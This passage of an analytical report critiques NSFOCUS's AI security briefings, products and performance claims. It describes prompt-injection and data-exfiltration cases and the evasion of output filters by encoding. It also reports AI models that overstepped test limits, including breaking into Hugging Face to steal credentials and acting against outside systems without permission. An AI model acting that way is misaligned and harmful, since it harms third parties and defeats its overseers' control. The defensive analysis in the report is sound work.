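Verizon uses "Lost and Stolen Assets" for things that go missing, such as a laptop left on a train or a stolen box of files. "Miscellaneous Errors" is the better category for a key that a developer publishes by accident, because the key has not gone missing. NSFOCUS translates the Verizon label into Chinese as "lost and stolen *credentials*", which makes the category seem to fit leaked keys better than it does. If the GitHub and Docker Hub cases moved to "Miscellaneous Errors", that category would rise from zero to 20% of the briefing, and web application attacks would fall from 30% to 20%.

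The label "Social Engineering" for the Gemini case is also doubtful. The term usually means deceiving a person, but here the attacker manipulates a model while the employee uses it normally. The label suits the vLex case better, because that attack requires a lawyer to believe that the false login window is real.

The most serious error is in the Gainsight case. Gainsight's software connects to customer records held by Salesforce. According to the narrative, attackers abused the access tokens for that connection, and Google thought the theft might affect more than 200 Salesforce customer systems. The ATT&CK table, however, describes stolen keys for Amazon's cloud, copied databases and private code from the software company Red Hat, none of which appear in the narrative.

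The table also names the security company Rapid7 as a source. Rapid7's *Crimson Collective* (2025) describes a group that attacked Amazon cloud customers in September and claimed to have taken Red Hat's code. SC Media's *AWS environments under threat from Crimson Collective* includes other details of that campaign that appear in the table, such as new user accounts and changed database passwords. NSFOCUS probably carried the table over from its previous issue by mistake. One heading in the ninth briefing still reads "September–October".

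NSFOCUS's account of the Oracle case has smaller faults. Its title names the criminal group Cl0p as the attacker, but according to the text, the attackers were only posing as Cl0p. The ATT&CK table includes encrypting a victim's data, with a note that the attackers did not encrypt anything. NSFOCUS also writes that "we observed" the intruders running commands, but doesn't otherwise claim to have investigated the break-ins. That sentence may come from Google's report on the attacks, which NSFOCUS lists as a source.

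The briefings' explanations of how leaks happen are usually more useful than their titles, labels and totals. A Chinese-speaking security team can read ten explanations in one place and check whether its own systems have the same weaknesses. The briefings link to the original research, which is a better source for quoting figures.

### The incident posts of 2026

NSFOCUS planned to focus its 2026 briefings on the data security of AI components in the cloud. Its *AI Security Incident Case* posts also cover incidents other than data leaks. One describes how attackers took over well-known Instagram accounts through a flaw in Meta's AI support assistant. Another describes how the chatbots Grok and Gemini gave false answers when people asked them to verify a photograph of a cemetery. A third covers Sysdig's July report of ransomware that used an AI agent to carry out an entire attack.

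Two of the posts concern models that attacked outside systems during tests. In July, according to NSFOCUS, OpenAI models went beyond the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, stealing cloud credentials in the process. In August, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had acted without permission against real software maintainers and outside systems. The institute was evaluating the models' hacking abilities but had not explicitly told them to attack. The January additions to the matrix have no clear entry for such behaviour.

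## What NSFOCUS recommends and who uses its work

NSFOCUS gave its most general advice on protecting large models in its October 2025 post about a product launch, alongside the products themselves. The advice has four steps. An organisation first identifies what it has to protect. It then assesses the risks through compliance checks, security tests and red teaming, and decides which need attention first. Next it builds defences around the computing hardware, training data, model, applications and outside components. Finally, in daily operation, it manages the infrastructure, repeats the compliance checks and deals with new risks.

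The first step can be hard because employees may set up a model without telling the security team. In its yearbook, NSFOCUS counted 36,167 large-model services in China that were open to the internet in 2025. Some are presumably public on purpose, but a company can't protect the others until it knows about them.

The later steps depend on who runs the model. An organisation that runs its own model should sort risks by stage and assign duties by role. At a hospital, for example, one team might check patient records before training and another might keep the servers up to date.

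NSFOCUS separates access to outside commercial models through an API, the interface that programs use, from access through a website. It doesn't explain why, but an API gives the customer more control. The customer's own software sends each request, so the customer can put a filter between that software and the model. When an employee pastes a contract into a chat website, the employer has to rely on network controls and staff rules.

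### Compliance first, data security last

NSFOCUS also recommends an order for the work:

1. compliance with the law;
2. content barriers, which filter what goes into and comes out of the model;
3. prompt engineering, or writing the model's standing instructions well;
4. fine-tuning;
5. training;
6. data security.

It says this order suits the maturity of the technology, the engineering costs and the budgets that companies have.

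The early part of the order is sensible for a public chatbot in China, which has to meet official requirements before it can operate. A filter is also cheaper than retraining, and a company can add one to a finished model. Shushi Consulting (数世咨询, 2025), a Chinese research firm, makes the same point about cost in its September 2025 market survey, *安全优先的大模型*. The survey lists filters, content control, and testing and registration services as the most mature products, but it relies on information from suppliers, who have an interest in calling their products mature.

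The case for leaving data security until last is much weaker. Shushi distinguishes public services, which mainly need registration and content control, from models that companies use internally, where the key task is to prevent data leaks. For instance, a personnel system normally lets employees open only certain records. If employees can question a model with access to the whole database, one of them may learn a colleague's salary. The answer would be polite and lawful in tone, so a filter for forbidden content could easily let it through.

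NSFOCUS's January 2026 post on cloud threats describes an unprotected data server behind two AI companion apps. The server exposed 43 million chat records and other data from more than 400,000 users, without any attack on a model. Restricting access to a server costs far less than fine-tuning a model, so cost is a poor reason to delay it.

Compliance also includes some data work. A Chinese safety standard for generative AI has a chapter of requirements for training data before its chapter on models, so a developer that has to meet such a standard can't leave its training data until the sixth phase. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation of the standard.

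NSFOCUS uses a different order elsewhere. Its undated "Four-Layer Defense" puts checks on training data in the first layer, along with the choice of model and an inventory of the model's software components. The yearbook has the same arrangement.

The order makes more sense for expensive measures. In the yearbook, NSFOCUS recommends homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and a blockchain for tamper-proof logs. A small company could reasonably postpone both. Before anyone uses the system, though, the company should still close open databases and decide which records the model may read.

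### Advice on keys and intrusions

In its ninth cloud leak briefing, NSFOCUS tells companies to scan code, container images and software packages for keys before publication, and to check old images too. The briefing also recommends fixing the versions of outside packages, so that an automatic update can't bring in a malicious one, and using credentials that expire quickly where possible. After a leak, it says, companies should assume that an attacker has every key in the affected environment and replace them all. This advice responds to the Docker Hub case, where some developers removed their exposed keys, mostly without cancelling them.

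In the January post, NSFOCUS cites a Verizon finding that the median time to fix a leaked credential was 94 days. A key that expires after one day would be useless for almost all of that period. NSFOCUS also advises customers to limit tokens per minute, pay for model services in advance and turn off automatic top-ups, so that a thief can spend only what is left in the account.

The briefing's most specific advice against intrusions is to block AI servers from reaching the internal address where cloud machines get their credentials. This would probably have stopped the attack on ChatGPT's custom GPTs. NSFOCUS also recommends fixing serious flaws quickly and using firewall rules as a temporary defence.

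The advice on hidden instructions is less convincing. NSFOCUS recommends removing them from documents before the model reads the text, and asking a person to confirm sensitive actions, which include viewing a document, sending mail and changing settings. Confirmation makes sense before an agent sends mail, but an employee who wants a summary of fifty files would have to approve each one, and would probably soon stop reading the requests.

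The briefing's recommendations also fail to address unfiltered output, which NSFOCUS names as a cause of both the Gemini and vLex flaws. They cover only the input and the confirmation of actions. NSFOCUS's January post does recommend filtering output by keywords and text patterns, but an attacker could get around these filters by telling the model to encode the stolen text. In the Gemini case, stopping the chat window from loading images from unknown addresses would have been more reliable.

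The January post also suggests telling the model, in its standing instructions, to ignore high-risk requests. This may help a little, but the model can still follow the attacker's text instead.

### The products behind the advice

NSFOCUS sells products for the first three steps. The three agent tools in the table come from NSFOCUS's January 2026 release.

| Step | Product | What it does |
|---|---|---|
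| Identify | AI Agent Asset and Risk Governance System | Lists the models, tools, MCP connections, knowledge bases and prompts that agents use |
| Assess | AI-SCAN | Attacks a model with prepared test cases and reports the failures |
| Assess | AI Agent Red Team Assessment and Continuous Validation Platform | Writes attacks to suit a particular agent and tries them in short or long conversations |
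| Defend | AI-UTM | Filters traffic in front of a model or an application |
| Defend | Runtime Intent and Behavior Security Protection | Models an agent's responsibilities and blocks unauthorised access and data leaks |

For daily operation, AI-UTM keeps records of what goes in and out, and can use AI-SCAN's results to set its rules.

NSFOCUS explained in July 2025 that a user starts a test with AI-SCAN by entering the model's address and access key and picking one of four compliance templates. The tool has a library of more than 100,000 test cases and simulates 21 types of attack. It evaluates the answers in several ways, such as comparing them with expected text or checking whether the model refused. It also scans model files for backdoors and the surrounding software for known flaws.

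NSFOCUS says on the product page that a single task takes less than 30 minutes. Running all 100,000 cases in that time would require more than 55 answers a second, so a task probably runs only some of them. Buyers may want to ask how many cases a normal test includes.

AI-UTM filters text in three stages. It first searches for more than 300,000 sensitive words. NSFGPT, the company's own model, then checks for disguised versions of forbidden content. The third stage considers the earlier conversation, up to 128,000 tokens, which could help catch a user who splits a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions. AI-UTM also divides computing capacity into three priority levels, so that a surge in demanding requests doesn't shut out the most important users.

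Shushi warns buyers that some suppliers exaggerate their abilities by confusing keyword matching with real analysis of meaning. NSFOCUS says AI-UTM both matches keywords and analyzes meaning. A buyer could check this by writing forbidden requests in words that are not on the keyword list.

### What the performance figures mean

NSFOCUS's figures for these products vary from one text to another, and sometimes within the same text.

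| Claim | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in AI-SCAN | 21 types | 22 subcategories |
| Software that AI-SCAN checks | More than 450 components | 13 components, with more than 450 known flaws |
| What "over 140" refers to | Large models | "LLM evaluation standard frameworks" |
| What the filters identify with over 99% accuracy | Sensitive information | Risky content |

Some of these differences are probably mistakes in translation or copying. The product page and the October post apply the 99% figure to sensitive information, while the yearbook applies it to risky content. This last difference is more important, because finding a bank card number is much easier than deciding whether a joke about a politician breaks the rules.

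NSFOCUS gives the figure without a test set, a false-alarm rate or the share of cases the filter misses. Accuracy alone can be very misleading when few messages should be flagged. For example, if 1% of messages contain sensitive information, a filter that flags nothing is 99% accurate.

A real filter at this level could also raise many false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 messages are sensitive, and the filter catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 990 messages correctly and 990 wrongly, so half of its alarms would be false. NSFOCUS is familiar with the problem. Its 2024 call for research proposals, run with the China Computer Federation, set targets for a content detector's accuracy, recall and false alarms.

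NSFOCUS gives no performance figures at all for the three agent tools in its January release.

### Analyst reports

Outside firms have assessed NSFOCUS's products, but the results are little evidence of how well the products work. In *NSFOCUS AI-Scan Gains Recognition from Authoritative Institution*, NSFOCUS (2026) announced that the research firm IDC had included it in an October 2025 evaluation of Chinese platforms for testing large models. NSFOCUS says it exceeded the requirements in all six areas, which include model, data and content security, but it does not give its scores or its competitors' scores.

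The company reported another listing in September 2026. According to *NSFOCUS Recognized in Gartner Emerging Market Quadrant for AI Application Security* (NSFOCUS, 2026), the research firm Gartner placed it among the "Specialists" in a report on established suppliers. Both announcements are press releases, so copies on other websites would not be independent evidence.

Shushi's survey is a more direct source. Shushi found about 30 suppliers of large-model protection in China, of which 23 took part, and recommended six: NSFOCUS, Qi An Xin, China Unicom's digital subsidiary, Volcano Engine, Anquan Shuzhi (安泉数智) and 360. It chose them using survey data, its analysts' opinions, and each supplier's investment, research, products and service. Shushi required participants to promise that their data were true, but doesn't mention testing the products.

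NSFOCUS wrote the survey's section on its own products, which repeats the 99% figure. The section describes a general solution, while the survey's other five examples are customer projects. However, NSFOCUS claims in its profile to have completed more than ten projects on compliance registration and attack testing for unnamed customers in finance, telecoms and government.

The profile also mentions the risk matrix and the SecLLM white paper among the company's publications, which shows that the matrix is part of NSFOCUS's reputation in the market. But Shushi doesn't use the matrix for its own analysis. It sorts risks into six types, including supply chain and infrastructure, while NSFOCUS has five areas.

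### Commentary on official tests

In "Cybersecurity 2026", NSFOCUS argues that open tests are stronger evidence than official lists of model projects. The argument appears in a note on the tests of AI for cybersecurity that CNCERT, the national emergency response centre, announced in May 2025. Only one of the seven tasks, filtering out unimportant security alerts, had also appeared in 2024. Detecting unsafe content from large models was the only task about the security of AI, while the others used AI to find attacks, weak systems or suspicious credit card activity.

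NSFOCUS predicted that suppliers would use the tests to build their brands and that customers would use them as a "shopping cart". NSFOCUS could gain from both because it came second in the 2024 round, which the note doesn't mention. The results may also count towards science prizes and the selection of talented staff, so suppliers have reasons to enter besides sales.

The yearbook is more critical of the US government's evaluation of DeepSeek. American officials compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Besides the results on hijacking and jailbreaks, they found that DeepSeek cost 35% more on average for similar performance and repeated what they considered misleading political narratives four times as often. Downloads of Chinese models had nevertheless risen by almost 1,000% since DeepSeek released R1.

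NSFOCUS argues that the report was meant to strengthen confidence in the American industry and could harm DeepSeek's suppliers and users. This may be true, but it doesn't show that the measurements were wrong. NSFOCUS doesn't dispute any particular figure or offer a test of its own, although AI-SCAN's jailbreak tests could have provided a useful comparison.

The political result is harder to check in this way. AI-SCAN tests whether answers comply with Chinese rules, while the American officials judged answers by their own view of what was misleading, so the same answer could pass one test and fail the other.

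### Standards and China's official framework

NSFOCUS has a documented but modest role in standards for large models. According to its profile in Shushi's survey, it helped draft a security reference architecture for large models in the cloud. It was also among the first members of an industry group on the subject, which also includes Qi An Xin. A reference architecture shows how the parts of a secure system fit together and is not a binding national standard.

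In the same survey, two competitors report more central roles than NSFOCUS does. 360 says it co-leads the large-model group in China's national AI standards work, and Qi An Xin says it helped draft an official guide on security emergencies in generative AI services. Huawei, 360 and Qi An Xin were among the twelve bodies that wrote a July 2025 white paper on AI governance, but NSFOCUS was not.

In the yearbook, NSFOCUS says companies should test models against national standards and China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 2.0. It says this version has more detailed risk categories, a principle of governing risks by grade, and stronger coverage of an AI system's whole life cycle.

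The matrix also covers the whole life cycle, and its categories have become more detailed. The yearbook uses it to compare the main risks of two years, with 14 entries for 2024 and 24 for 2025. The later list adds risks such as attacks through MCP tools and theft of data through a model's API. The clearest difference is that the framework calls for different treatment of different grades of risk, while the yearbook's lists, like the 2026 additions, have no grades. A company that wants to follow the framework would have to assign the grades itself.

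Neither list includes the loss of human control over AI. NSFOCUS discusses this danger in the yearbook, together with misuse, but only as a challenge for foreign companies and institutions. For Chinese ones, it names data protection and the security and reliability of models as the challenges.
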